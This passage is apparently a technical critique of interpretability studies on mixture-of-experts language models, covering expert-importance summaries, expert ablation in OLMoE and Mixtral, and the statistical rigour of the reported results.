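If a summary identifies important experts, $\Delta$ should be positive on average. Four summaries, five layers and three models gave 60 tests. None met the researchers' criteria, and every effect had a Cohen's d below 0.23.

To check that the method could detect an effect, they repeated it with the router's weight for the individual token instead of an average over the corpus. One of 15 tests succeeded, in OLMoE's last layer, with d = 0.231. But counting this as a success seems to break their own rule, which treats a result as noise if two statistical tests disagree. The t-test gives p = 0.0013, but the Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.019, which misses the corrected threshold of 0.01. They rejected a nearly equal result in Qwen (d = 0.222) with p-values of 0.002 and 0.036, so they should either accept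 both results or reject both.

The audit may also be too small to find weak effects. With 200 positions and a strict significance threshold of 0.0025, an effect would need a d of about 0.27 to have an 80% chance of detection. The researchers describe the signs of the effects as inconsistent, but 44 of the 60 are positive. For average activation size, 14 of 15 are positive, with a mean d of 0.065. The tests aren't fully independent, but the pattern looks more like a small real relationship than none. These summaries are therefore poor guides to an expert's importance for a particular token, though they may still carry some information about it.

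Another of their experiments helps explain why so many interventions do little. In OLMoE, they removed up to seven of the eight active experts in one layer at a single position. In the tested layers from 0 to 9, the average increase in loss was at most 0.083 nats. In the last layer, the average increase was 0.431 nats, mostly because of large increases at a few positions, and the median was below 0.02.

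For the demographic result, Lee and colleagues changed only layer 8 in OLMoE, where removing seven experts raises the loss by just 0.070 nats. Their reweighting replaced about three of the eight experts. Changing any experts in that layer would probably have little effect, so the small shift in stereotype preference is weak evidence about the role of the particular experts they changed.

Training also doesn't guarantee that the router picks the most useful experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), which compares a model's usual selections with alternatives that run the same number of experts, points out that the training loss reflects only the experts that ran. A router can keep sending legal terms to one expert because it has always done so, even though another would work equally well.

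Matched comparisons can still find experts that matter. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) examined layer 19 of Mixtral, which runs two of eight experts. In causal tracing, researchers disturb the prompt with noise, then restore part of the original computation to see how well the model recovers the correct answer. Restoring the contributions of the two experts the router originally selected worked better than restoring other pairs, by 0.303 on the paper's scale (95% interval 0.217 to 0.385) over 128 cases. When the comparison was limited to experts that ran either with or without the noise, the advantage fell to 0.176 but remained significant.

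To test register or stance, the same approach would start with experts whose use varies with the signal even when the word stays the same. It would then compare the effect of removing them with the effect of removing experts that are used equally often but don't respond to the signal.
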